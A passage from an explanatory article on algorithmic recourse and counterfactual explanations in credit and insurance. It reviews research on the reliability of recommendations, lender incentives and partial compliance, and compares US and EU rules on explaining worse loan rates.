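|---|---|---|
| Raise the building | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Move some belongings upstairs | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Do both | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Raise the building and add a finished basement | 0.21 | 0.45 |

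Flood losses vary so much that the constraint was impossible to meet even at 80% confidence. The researchers instead used a softer rule that favours plans with the lowest upper bounds, which here are the last two. The strict constraint's guarantee doesn't cover plans chosen this way.

Adding a finished basement is strange advice for someone worried about floods. The upper bound describes losses among houses that already have these features. It doesn't predict what would happen if this owner rebuilt hers, so a plan can look reliable and still rest on a causal error. Fernandes Machado and Huang state that their recommendations reflect associations. Another odd result they noticed is that the model assigns a smaller benefit to raising a building than to moving belongings, perhaps because only 14% of the buildings in the training data were elevated.

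Comparing the new upper bound of 0.56 with the old prediction of 0.46 also makes moving the belongings look worse than it is, because the first number is for a bad flood after the move and the second is for an average flood before it. A fairer comparison would use the upper bound for both.

### How few recommendations pass

The second dataset allows that comparison. It contains 98,058 synthetic car insurance policies that imitate a real Canadian programme, in which insurers track how people drive. The model predicts claims per year. Drivers can change their rush-hour driving and avoid extreme acceleration and braking. For one high-risk driver, Fernandes Machado and Huang set a target of 20%, or 0.2 claims a year:

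| Change | Predicted frequency | Upper bound | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 39% | No |
| No extreme acceleration | 18% | 35% | No |
| No extreme acceleration or braking | 12% | 24% | No |
| No extreme braking or rush-hour driving | 10% | 20% | Yes |
| No extreme acceleration or braking, and morning instead of evening rush hour | 7% | 18% | Yes |

Every plan lowers both figures, even those that fail. The plan in the fourth row meets the target exactly, so a target of 19% would have excluded it.

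They then generated recommendations for 1,000 drivers with four methods: WhatIf, NICE, MOC and DiCE, which searches for a set of plans that differ from one another. Between 0.2% and 3.8% of the recommendations passed at 80% confidence. The last two columns of the table give the average number of features changed, out of three.

| Method | Valid | Pass at 80% | Pass at 95% | Changes, all plans | Changes, plans that pass |
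|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhatIf | 100% | 3.34% | 1.04% | 1.43 | 2.73 |
| NICE | 100% | 3.78% | 1.08% | 1.16 | 2.59 |
| MOC | 74% | 0.23% | 0.08% | 1.09 | 3.00 |
| DiCE | 100% | 2.98% | 0.95% | 1.57 | 2.68 |

These figures show that ordinary recommendations rarely pass, but reliable plans may still be common. Most of the methods look for small changes, so their plans tend to move the prediction just inside the target, which leaves the upper bound almost certainly outside it. MOC made the smallest changes and had the lowest pass rate. In this dataset, the three changeable features have only 16 combinations, so an insurer could check all of them for each driver.

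The plans that passed also lowered the predicted frequency by 61% on average, compared with 26% without the constraint. Part of this difference follows from the constraint itself, because the upper bound can be below the target only if the prediction is well below it.

For this driver, the test means less than it appears to. Claims come in whole numbers, so her actual frequency in any year is 20% or less only if she makes none. Under the Poisson distribution that the model assumes, someone who expects 0.22 claims a year already has an 80% chance of making none. Avoiding extreme acceleration and braking would raise that chance to 89%, yet this plan fails the test. Fernandes Machado and Huang acknowledge that their guarantee concerns observed claims, not a person's underlying risk.

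If the insurer charges what the model implies, her premium falls as soon as the prediction does, even if she has just as many accidents. An unreliable recommendation hurts the insurer first, and her later if the insurer notices and raises the price. The homeowner has more at stake, because she could pay for building work and still suffer the same damage.

### What the guarantee covers

Let α be the share of misses that the insurer tolerates, 20% in these examples. If an accepted profile has an outcome above the target, that outcome is also above its upper bound, which happens to at most a share α of the population. So at most 20% of all policyholders are both accepted and above the target. From this, Fernandes Machado and Huang derive a minimum chance of success for accepted profiles:

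P(success given acceptance) ≥ 1 − α / P(accepted)

P(accepted) is the share of all policyholders whose current profiles would pass, so the 3.8% of recommendations that passed doesn't belong in this formula. With α at 20%, the guarantee shrinks quickly as fewer profiles pass:

| Share of policyholders accepted | Guaranteed chance of success |
|---|---|
| 100% | 80% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 25% | 20% |
| 20% or less | None |

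An upper bound is never lower than the prediction, so a profile can pass only if its prediction meets the target. If a driver with a median prediction wants a 10% reduction, fewer than half of all profiles can pass, and her guarantee is below 60%. A driver whose prediction is in the lowest fifth gets no guarantee. The guarantee for the driver with a prediction of 22% could be close to 80%, because almost everyone else's prediction is below her target.

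But that figure would mostly describe ordinary drivers who never needed advice. The guarantee applies to a profile drawn at random from the population, whereas a search picks the recommended profile because its prediction is low. Some predictions are low only because the model is wrong, and a search is especially likely to find those.

In a small example from the same paper, four profiles are equally common, and a method recommends one of them to everybody. The model predicts a good outcome for that profile, so every recommendation is valid, but the actual outcome is always bad. The method still counts as reliable at α = 25% under the paper's definition, because only a quarter of the population has the profile. If only 1% had it, the same useless advice would count as reliable at α = 1%.

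Fernandes Machado and Huang say that the bound doesn't certify the particular recommendation a person receives. They suggest testing the accepted region on a second calibration set, or using conformal methods that account for selection. They take the target as given and don't test how changing it affects the results. The constraint is therefore useful for screening out doubtful advice, but an insurer shouldn't tell a customer that her plan has an 80% chance of working.

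### Getting only part of the way

People seldom carry out a plan exactly. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in her account. A bank refuses her a loan and tells her to raise the balance to $14,000. She decides to earn $5,000 more a year and save it, which takes two years. She assumes that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough, and that earning more and being two years older won't matter. The explanation supports neither assumption, and a complex model can violate both.

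Günther and colleagues want lenders to check such assumptions and print the results on a card. Their sample card, for a simple model trained on German credit data, has advice for an applicant to open a savings account and put in 100 Deutsche Marks. According to the card, more savings would also work and housing makes no difference, but the advice holds only if the applicant doesn't open a checking account, and a change of job could alter the decision. For an interest rate, a card could give the range of changes that would keep the rate at or below 10%.

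Barocas and colleagues point out that people often have to change a feature gradually. In a model that isn't monotonic, stopping partway can do as much harm as overshooting. If a model favours more debt only above a certain income, someone who takes on the debt before her income reaches that level damages her application.

Advice can also change after each attempt. *Iterative Partial Fulfillment of Counterfactual Explanations* (Zhou, 2023) studies people who complete part of a plan, reapply, and receive a new plan if the model rejects them again. In one constructed example, a model approves applicants with $10,000 in savings and $1,000 of debt, and also those with $40,000 and $4,000. An applicant with $20,000 and $2,000 is told to aim for $40,000 and $4,000. She gets halfway, to $30,000 and $3,000, and is then told to aim for $10,000 and $1,000. If she gets halfway again, she returns to her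 original $20,000 and $2,000.

Partial effort can increase the total effort when a search method returns a plan that isn't the easiest one. Zhou proves that, under the usual distance formulas, if a method always finds the easiest plan, that plan stays the easiest as a person carries it out, so partial effort never increases the total. The experiments, all with yes/no predictions, gave mixed results for real search methods. On census data, people who completed 30% or 50% of each plan could need up to 80% more effort in total than those who completed one plan at once. On German credit data, partial completion reduced the total effort for two of the three methods, probably because their plans included more change than the model required. A lender could prevent much of this extra effort by remembering what it told each applicant last time.

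Falling short of a recommended change matters less when the outcome is a price, such as an interest rate, than when it is approval or rejection. At the lender that counts savings five times as heavily as salary, one applicant needs $5,000 more in savings to be approved, and saving less than that still leads to rejection. Another already qualifies at 12% and wants 10%. Every $1,000 she saves lowers her rate by half a point, so she benefits even if she doesn't reach 10%.

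| Extra savings | Applicant seeking approval | Borrower seeking 10% |
|---|---|---|
| None | Refused | 12% |
| $1,000 | Refused | 11.5% |
| $2,000 | Refused | 11% |
| $4,000 | Refused | 10% |
| $5,000 | Approved | 9.5% |

If both save only $2,000, the first gains nothing beyond the savings, while the second gets halfway to her target and pays about $170 less interest on a three-year loan of $10,000.

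She benefits because the rate falls steadily as her savings grow. Monotonicity alone would ensure only that the rate doesn't rise. The earlier model with a long flat stretch at 11% is monotonic too, but repaying debt within that stretch doesn't lower the rate. Credit grades work the same way, as a series of thresholds. How the model records a feature also matters. The high-risk driver would get a lower prediction if she only gave up extreme acceleration, but the model records just whether she had any such event per 1,000 miles. Cutting these events from ten to two wouldn't change her prediction.

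### Competition for the same outcome

Advice can stop working because too many people follow it. In *Setting the Right Expectations*, Fonseca, Bell and colleagues (2023) simulated 100 applicants competing for ten approvals in each round. The ten highest scorers left, and the rest received advice based on that round's cutoff. Between eight and twelve new applicants then joined. The researchers measured how many of those who had reached the old cutoff were approved in the next round.

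If half of the 90 refused applicants follow the advice exactly, 45 people reach the old cutoff, but at most ten of them can succeed. When at least half of the refused applicants acted and nine or more new applicants arrived each round, the success rate fell close to zero. In other versions, where people could exceed or fall short of the advice, results fluctuated a lot. Sometimes the cutoff fell, so people had done more than they needed to.

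These results come from artificial applicants and a fixed number of approvals. A fixed number is more realistic for a university with limited places than for a bank that can make more loans when more people qualify. A small rise in the lender's standard, like a small causal error, does less damage when the outcome is a price. Fonseca and colleagues suggest telling people the percentage chance that their plan will succeed by a given date. When the outcome is a price, the lender could give a range of likely rates.

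### Does recourse make decisions worse?

Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2023), in *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification*, prove that advice can increase a lender's error rate even when it makes people more likely to repay. They assume that the lender has the best possible yes/no model, and that everyone who follows the advice moves exactly to the cutoff, where the chance of repayment is one half.

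Suppose 100 refused applicants each have a 10% chance of repaying. The lender makes about ten mistakes by refusing them all, since about ten would have repaid. If they all improve just enough to reach the cutoff, a 50% chance of repaying, the lender approves them and about 50 default, so it makes about 50 mistakes. If they change their features enough to be approved without becoming more likely to repay, about 90 default. In a simulated example, the overall error rate rose from about 10% to 31% when applicants became more likely to repay, and to 50% when they didn't.

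However, an error rate doesn't measure profit. If a lender sets its cutoff where it expects to break even, it earns nothing on average from applicants at the cutoff, whether it lends to them or refuses them. Real improvement that brings applicants to the cutoff therefore doesn't cost the lender money, but the half who default may be worse off than if the lender had refused them.

The proof also depends on the outcome being binary. When a model sets a price, there is no single cutoff of maximum uncertainty for everyone to move to. For the driver whose predicted claims fall from 0.22 to 0.10 a year, error can be measured as the squared difference between predicted and actual claims. If claims follow a Poisson distribution, the average error of an accurate prediction equals the expected number of claims. The error falls from 0.22 to 0.10 if she really drives more safely, but rises to 0.22 +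 0.12², or about 0.234, if only the recorded features change. For prices of this kind, the warning applies only to changes that don't reduce risk.

Tests on three real datasets supported the theory for yes/no decisions, with some exceptions. On census data, Wachter and colleagues' method raised the error rate from 21% to 30% with logistic regression but lowered it from 15% to 5% with gradient-boosted trees. Fokkema and colleagues didn't know how real people's outcomes would change, so they estimated this with a separate model.

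They also show that a lender who expects people to follow its advice has a reason to tighten its cutoff. The same people would then be approved, but only after extra work. The lender benefits if that work makes them more likely to repay; otherwise, the advice has only created a burden. An insurer could similarly raise every price to offset the discounts it expects to give.

### When the lender updates its model

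A lender may retrain its model and then refuse someone who has completed their plan. Ferrario and Loi call this an "unfortunate counterfactual event". They propose that lenders record the counterfactuals they give out and use that record when they retrain.

Most later work tries to find advice that stays valid after the model is updated. *Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model Change* (2024) estimates the probability that a counterfactual stays valid across a specified set of possible models. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) sets a stricter requirement and considers updates that may result from the advice itself. If the original model accepts a plan, the new model must accept it too, however much of its training data comes from people who followed the advice.

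*Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* notes that equally accurate models may have no approved profile in common, or none that the person can reach with reasonable effort, so a plan that works under all of them may not exist.

Advice that is more likely to keep working also tends to demand more effort. In *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026) tested three methods for producing durable advice in 7,020 runs across 39 datasets. They generated advice under one model, then trained new models on fresh data and checked whether the advice still worked. The advice that lasted generally sent people towards profiles common among those with good outcomes. These profiles usually reflect the majority's behaviour, so minority groups often had to make larger changes. In many cases, the gap between groups kept growing after the advice had reached its maximum durability.

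Ganesh and colleagues argue that lenders should share the burden. When a lender updates its model, it can usually choose among several that are about equally accurate, and it could pick the one that honours the most past advice. If each model independently accepts a person's new profile with probability p, the chance that at least one of k models does so is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a person's plan has an independent 50% chance of working under each of ten models, the chance that it works under at least one of them is 99.9%. But the lender has to use one model for everybody. If it has advised 100 people, each with an independent 50% chance under each model, about 58 plans would work under the best of the ten models, compared with about 50 under a model chosen at random. In the experiments, choosing among 10 or 100 models raised the share of plans that worked, mostly where that share had been neither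 very low nor very high.

All of these tests used yes/no decisions. When the decision sets a price instead, a model update can have a milder effect, just as partial effort does. Suppose equally accurate models differ by up to half a percentage point on a borrower's rate. If she follows a plan meant to get her 10%, she might be offered 10.5%, which would cost her about $85 more over three years. To be sure of 10%, she would have to aim for 9.5% and save another $1,000. She may reasonably prefer to risk the higher rate, a choice that someone facing refusal doesn't have.

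### Treating the advice as a promise

Lenders could also commit to their advice. Wachter and colleagues suggested that lenders might agree by contract to give people the preferred outcome if those people meet the stated terms within a set period. Barocas and colleagues describe this as treating the explanation as a promise, which the lender would keep even if its model had changed. Ferrario and Loi object that the proposal leaves open what the contracts would contain and whether they would be practical for a company that has to give hundreds of explanations every few months.

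A promise of approval may be of little use to a borrower who will pay at most 10% interest, because the lender could keep it by offering the loan at 30%. A useful promise has to specify the rate, the amount, the term and a deadline.

A lender that promises a rate takes on the risk that interest rates will rise. Suppose it promises 9% on a three-year loan of $10,000, and rates rise by two points while the borrower works on her plan. A new customer with her profile would pay 11%, so keeping the promise costs the lender about $338 in interest. If rates fall instead, she can ignore the promise and borrow more cheaply elsewhere. Because the lender can lose from the promise but not gain when rates change, it would probably charge for the promise or keep the deadline short.

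The lender could limit this risk by promising a margin over a published benchmark rate, such as five percentage points. The borrower would bear the risk of changes in the market, and the lender that of changes in its own model. This seems fair, because the lender decides when and how to retrain the model. But the borrower would know less about her final payments and would need to understand what the benchmark is.

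The lender would also have to specify what must stay the same. If the promise depended only on the recommended change, the lender would owe 9% to someone who had paid off her debt but lost her job. But almost any change in her life would release the lender if every other feature had to stay exactly the same. The conditions on an explanation card could become the terms of the contract if they were few and clear.

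When the outcome is a price, such as an interest rate, the lender could promise a schedule instead of a single rate. It might offer half a percentage point off for every $1,000 of extra savings, up to $5,000, so a borrower who saved only $3,000 would still get 1.5 points off. However, a schedule would reveal more of the lender's pricing model than a single rate.

A lender that committed to a price would also need its advice to be reliable. At present, if a plan lowers the predicted risk but not the actual risk, the lender can retrain its model and raise the price. After committing, it would have to absorb the loss, so it would have good reason to check in advance whether people who make the change repay more often. Some lenders might decide it was safer to give no advice.

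## Who decides which outcome an explanation aims at?

A lender that gives advice also chooses which outcome the advice leads to. The applicant, for example, could get an 18% loan with a raise or a 9% loan by repaying $8,000 of debt. If she follows the standard method's recommendation, she will earn $45,000, still owe $18,000 and be offered the 18% loan. If she accepts, the lender will receive $1,567 more in interest than from the 9% loan, without having told her anything false.

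### When a lender gains from offering recourse

Olckers and Walsh (2026), in *Incentives to Offer Algorithmic Recourse*, ask when a lender would want to offer recourse. Their real-world example is Path to Apple Card, a programme in which Apple invites only some refused applicants to complete personalised steps towards approval. One applicant had to pay off an account in collections and cut more than $4,000 of card debt to under $670 in four months. Apple reported in January 2024 that over 200,000 people had been approved through the programme.

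In their model, an applicant is either profitable or unprofitable. The lender sees only a score, from which it works out the probability p that she is profitable. It can refuse her, accept her outright, or accept her on condition that she first completes a requirement of size r, such as a certain reduction in debt. Its expected profit is:

- 0 if it refuses her
- p · a_H − (1 − p) · a_L if it accepts her outright
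- p · q_H · (a_H + δr) + (1 − p) · q_L · (δr − a_L) if it offers recourse

Here a_H is the lender's gain from a profitable applicant and a_L is its loss from an unprofitable one. Completing the requirement makes either kind of applicant worth δr more to the lender. Profitable applicants complete it with probability q_H and unprofitable ones with probability q_L, and both probabilities fall as the requirement gets harder. Unprofitable applicants find it at least as hard as profitable ones, so they are no more likely to complete it.

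Without recourse, the lender has a single cutoff, the value of p at which accepting someone earns it nothing. Offering recourse at that point is profitable, because people who complete the requirement become more valuable to the lender and some unprofitable applicants drop out. The lender therefore offers recourse on both sides of the old cutoff. This gives people just below it a chance to qualify for a loan they would have been refused, but people just above it must now complete the requirement to get a loan they would have received anyway.

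In Olckers and Walsh's numerical example, acceptance is worth 5 units to an applicant and the old cutoff is 60%. The last two columns of the table follow from their formulas.

| Chance that she is profitable | Without recourse | With recourse | Share who complete the requirement | Her average benefit, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Refused | Refused | – | 0 and 0 |
| 50% | Refused | Conditional offer | 19% | 0 and 0.19 |
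| 60% | Accepted | Conditional offer | 21% | 5 and 0.22 |
| 65% | Accepted | Conditional offer | 26% | 5 and 0.33 |
| 70% | Accepted | Accepted | – | 5 and 5 |

The effect sizes depend on invented numbers, including requirements that most people find too burdensome to complete, so only the direction of the result might carry over to real lenders. The model also has only one lender, and Olckers and Walsh leave competition to later work. Someone who could get the same loan elsewhere would lose much less.

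More effective recourse doesn't solve the problem. If the requirement improves applicants more, the lender imposes it on more people on both sides of the cutoff. In the example, the lender also makes the requirement harder for applicants at 65%, though easier for those at 60%. The lender still doesn't offer recourse to everybody, which is what Venkatasubramanian and Alfano would want. It would do so only if some requirement either made even unprofitable applicants worth accepting or deterred all of them.

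The model has no prices, but a lender that sets them faces a similar choice. Suppose that after funding costs and expected losses, the lender would make $615 on the applicant's loan at 18%, or $448 at 9% if she first repaid her debt. If the lender doesn't mention the 9% loan, it earns $615 when she accepts the 18% loan and nothing when she declines. If it tells her, it earns $448, assuming she repays the debt and takes the loan. Not telling her is more profitable on average whenever the chance that she accepts the 18% loan is above 73%. So the more likely an applicant is to accept the expensive loan, the less reason the lender has to tell her about the cheaper one.

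### Selling the explanation

Lenders could also earn money from explanations. Greene, Martens and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities*, suggest that advertising could pay for explanations that companies now have little reason to provide, and examine what might go wrong. When a bank rejects a loan applicant, advertisers would bid in an instant auction to appear beside her explanation, and the bank would get a share of the ad revenue. Likely bidders include debt consolidation firms and bankruptcy lawyers.

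The bank could then choose whichever true explanation attracts the highest bid. In their example, a job applicant could get an interview by learning Python or by getting an MBA. If business schools pay more for advertisements, the employer has a reason to recommend the MBA, which takes far more time and money. An explanation that mentions debt to the applicant with the 18% offer would attract bids from debt consolidation firms. Consolidation would move her $18,000 of debt to a new creditor without reducing it, so she would still pay 18%.

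Greene and colleagues simulated several ways for a lender to exploit such a market. They used German credit data and scaled the results up to an estimated 75.5 million US credit card applications a year. They assumed that advertisers would pay ten times as much for four of the features as for the rest.

| Lender's strategy | Revenue a year | Increase | Revenue per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore advertising value | $4.5 million | – | 6 cents |
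| Favour the expensive features | $9.4 million | 110% | 13 cents |
| Add an expensive feature that isn't needed | $11.2 million | 151% | 15 cents |
| Refuse more applicants | $14.7 million | 229% | 20 cents |
| Refuse more and add the feature | $45.1 million | 907% | 60 cents |

Even the most lucrative strategy brings in only 60 cents per application, though the percentages look alarming. A lender would lose far more by turning away a profitable borrower, and the simulation leaves out that loss. Favouring an expensive feature is a more realistic worry, because it costs the lender almost nothing.

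### US law: one notice for refusals, another for prices

The law may limit this freedom, depending on whether a worse rate triggers a duty to explain, whether the explanation must include what would improve the rate, and who chooses the comparison behind it.

In the US, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give the principal reasons for an "adverse action". Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.2*, this includes denying an application because the lender doesn't offer the requested interest rate, unless it makes a counteroffer that the applicant accepts.

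Suppose the applicant asked for 9% and the lender offered 18%. She has a right to the reasons only if she turns the offer down, even though accepting it means paying the extra $1,567. If she never asked for a particular rate, the lender may not have refused her anything. The lender can choose to send the reasons with the counteroffer so that she can read them before she decides.

In her case the reasons would be useful. They must reflect the factors the lender actually used, and only debt affects its rates, so she would learn that debt was the problem. But the lender could write only "amount of debt", without mentioning the $10,000 limit or the 9% loan.

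With more factors, the choice of comparison would matter too. The CFPB lets the lender compare the applicant with either people who only just passed or all applicants. Both methods suit refusals better than prices. "Just passed" could mean just qualifying for any loan or just qualifying for one at 9%, and the applicant may differ from these two groups in different ways.

Congress dealt with part of this gap in 2003. A borrower who got worse terms instead of a refusal generally received no notice, and so might never find out about a mistake in her credit report. Congress therefore added a risk-based pricing notice to the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Under the CFPB's *§ 1022.72 General requirements for risk-based pricing notices*, a lender must send one if it uses a consumer report, such as a credit report, and on that basis offers terms materially worse than the best terms a substantial proportion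 of its customers can get. The lender can decide who qualifies for a notice in any of these ways:

- It compares each customer's terms directly with other customers' terms.
- It sets a cutoff credit score, normally one that about 60% of its customers fall below, and notifies everyone below it.
- It sorts customers into price tiers and notifies everyone outside the cheapest one. With five or more tiers, it can leave out roughly the cheapest third.

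The applicant's lender has two tiers, so under the tier method she would get a notice if the lender relied at least partly on a credit report. Under the score method, she would not get one if her score was above the cutoff, even though she pays twice the best rate. Under the CFPB's *§ 1022.74 Exceptions*, the lender also does not have to send a notice if she applied for a loan at exactly 18% and got it.

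Under the CFPB's *§ 1022.73 Content, form, and timing of risk-based pricing notices*, the applicant would receive the notice before signing. She would learn that a credit report helped set her terms, and that these may be worse than the terms for people with better credit histories. If the lender used a credit score, she would also see the score, the range of possible scores and up to four factors that lowered hers, or five if recent credit enquiries are among them.

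Those factors explain her score but not her rate. The lender doesn't have to disclose its best rate, how far hers is from it, or what would lower hers. The notice mainly helps people find and correct errors in their credit reports, and she has nothing to correct if her report accurately shows $18,000 of debt.

Lenders have had less federal guidance on algorithms since May 12, 2025, when the CFPB withdrew dozens of documents, listed in *Withdrawn Guidance*. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it had told lenders that using a complex algorithm didn't excuse them from giving specific reasons. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024), it had warned them not to pick a reason from a sample form if it wasn't the real one. It also withdrew a 2024 circular on digital intermediaries, such as comparison sites, that steer customers towards particular products.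 Regulation B still requires lenders to give accurate and specific reasons, so their legal duty hasn't changed.

The CFPB has since removed or narrowed three other protections in Regulation B. Two organisations sued over the changes in October 2026, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

Some states are adding their own duties. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from January 1, 2027, banks in Colorado must disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data that AI used to deny a loan, and let them correct mistakes. This should help people whose data is wrong more than people whose data is right and who want to know what to change.

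### EU law: a stronger right to an explanation

European borrowers have a stronger claim to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on February 27, 2025 that Article 15 of the GDPR entitled the customer to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to process their data. Handing over a complex formula would not be enough. An adequate explanation might describe how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

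Methods that only require the model's output to change can produce explanations that point to a worse result. Such a method could correctly tell the applicant who was offered a loan at 18% that the lender would have refused her if she had earned $1 less. The explanation that helps her is that she would have paid 9% if she had owed $8,000 less.

The right also covers only automated decisions that have legal effects or affect a person to a similar degree. A refusal of credit can meet that test, but the case didn't settle whether paying 18% instead of 9% does.

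Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right covers high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. The decision's effects must be as serious as the GDPR requires, and the person must believe the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. A higher interest rate might not qualify. The Act's list of high-risk systems explicitly includes pricing for life and health insurance, but for credit it mentions only creditworthiness and credit scores.

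As of December 2026, it is also unclear whether borrowers can rely on Article 86 yet. The article was due to apply from August 2, 2026. As the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that July postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, in the case of credit scoring until December 2, 2027. Article 86 is in a separate chapter from those duties but depends on the same classification of systems as high-risk, so the postponement may affect it too.

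The Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) comes closest to dealing with prices. Member states had to apply its rules from November 20, 2026. Under Article 13, lenders must tell consumers when an offer is personalised through automated processing of personal data. They have to disclose only that the offer is personalised, whether it is good or bad, so the applicant would get the same message at 9% as at 18%.

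Article 18 goes further by giving people the right to ask for human intervention when a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess whether they can repay. This includes a clear explanation of the assessment and its logic, a chance to give their own view, and a review of the assessment and of the decision to grant credit. The applicant could use this right even though the lender approved her. But if the lender first checks that she can repay and then sets the rate separately, it could argue that it has to explain only the first step.

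| Rule | Does a worse rate trigger it? | Must the lender explain what would improve the rate? | Who picks the comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation B reasons | Only if she asked for better terms and doesn't accept the counteroffer | No, only the main factors | The lender, among accepted methods |
| US risk-based pricing notice | Yes, if the lender used a consumer report and the terms are materially worse | No | The lender, among permitted methods |
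| GDPR, Article 15 | Unsettled | Not expressly, though an account of how other data would change the result may suffice | The company, subject to review by an authority or court |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Only if the effect is serious enough | No, only the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Not specified |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 13 | Any automated personalised offer does | No | No comparison needed |
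| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | No, automated assessment of creditworthiness does | No, only how the assessment works | Not specified |

None of these rules requires the lender to tell the applicant that repaying $8,000 would get her a 9% loan. In the US, she would most likely learn what had lowered her credit score. In the EU, she could ask how the assessment worked, and a helpful lender might explain how to get the 9% loan, but the lender would still choose which outcome to explain.

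### The lenders' side

Lenders have reasons other than profit for giving limited explanations. Greene and colleagues mention the expense of building explanations and the risk that customers use them in a legal challenge, in addition to gaming and the loss of trade secrets. As Olckers and Walsh note, Chen and colleagues showed in 2025 that a lender may withhold recourse even from people who would use it honestly, because others could use the same information to manipulate the model.

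The risk of gaming depends on the feature. A relative can top up a savings account for a week, whereas a debt usually stays on a credit report until someone pays it. Disclosing the $10,000 debt limit therefore seems fairly safe, although the applicant could repay her cards with an informal loan from her family and look less indebted than she is.

The Court of Justice has ruled that a company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the customer's interest against the company's. A country can't make a blanket rule denying access whenever a trade secret is at stake. A regulator could use the same arrangement to check whether a lender's explanations consistently aim at its more expensive loans, without showing the model to competitors.

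Letting borrowers choose the target would shift power to them more directly. An applicant could ask how to get a rate below 10%, and the lender would have to reveal only one plan. That limits how much the lender discloses about its pricing, but less so if she can ask many times. In a survey cited in PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026), 63% of US adults said they would let an AI agent compare credit offers for them. An agent could ask 20 lenders in a minute, which would help borrowers find the cheapest route to their target. It could also question one lender often enough to reconstruct its prices, so lenders would probably need to limit queries or answer only for verified customers.

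### Testing the notices

Existing US rules provide one way to test whether notices help. In an example from the CFPB, a card issuer sets its cutoff at a credit score of 720, so a customer who scores 719 gets a pricing notice and an otherwise similar customer who scores 720 doesn't. Researchers could follow people just above and below the cutoff for two years and see which group ends up with cheaper credit. If the issuer's prices don't also change at 720, any difference would probably be due to the notice.

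That would test only the current notice. To compare it with better ones, a lender could randomly assign borrowers who don't get its best rate to one of these versions:

- the current notice
- the current notice plus the lender's best rate and the main factors behind the borrower's own rate
- a plan for reaching the best rate
- an invitation to name a rate and receive a plan for it

Researchers should measure the rates that people later pay at any lender, since a good notice may lead them to shop around. They should also count total interest and the cost of carrying out the plan, and include people who accepted the first offer, because Regulation B does not require lenders to give them reasons. If 10% of borrowers normally get a better rate within a year and a new notice raised this to 12%, a trial would need about 3,900 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference,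 a number that a large lender could recruit.

The same trial could test the lenders' fear of gaming. Suppose borrowers who learn about the $10,000 limit bring their recorded debt below it. If they then default as often as similar people who still owe $18,000, the lender has given them a discount without reducing its risk. If they default less often, the lender can afford to charge them less and has a reason to tell the next applicant about the limit.
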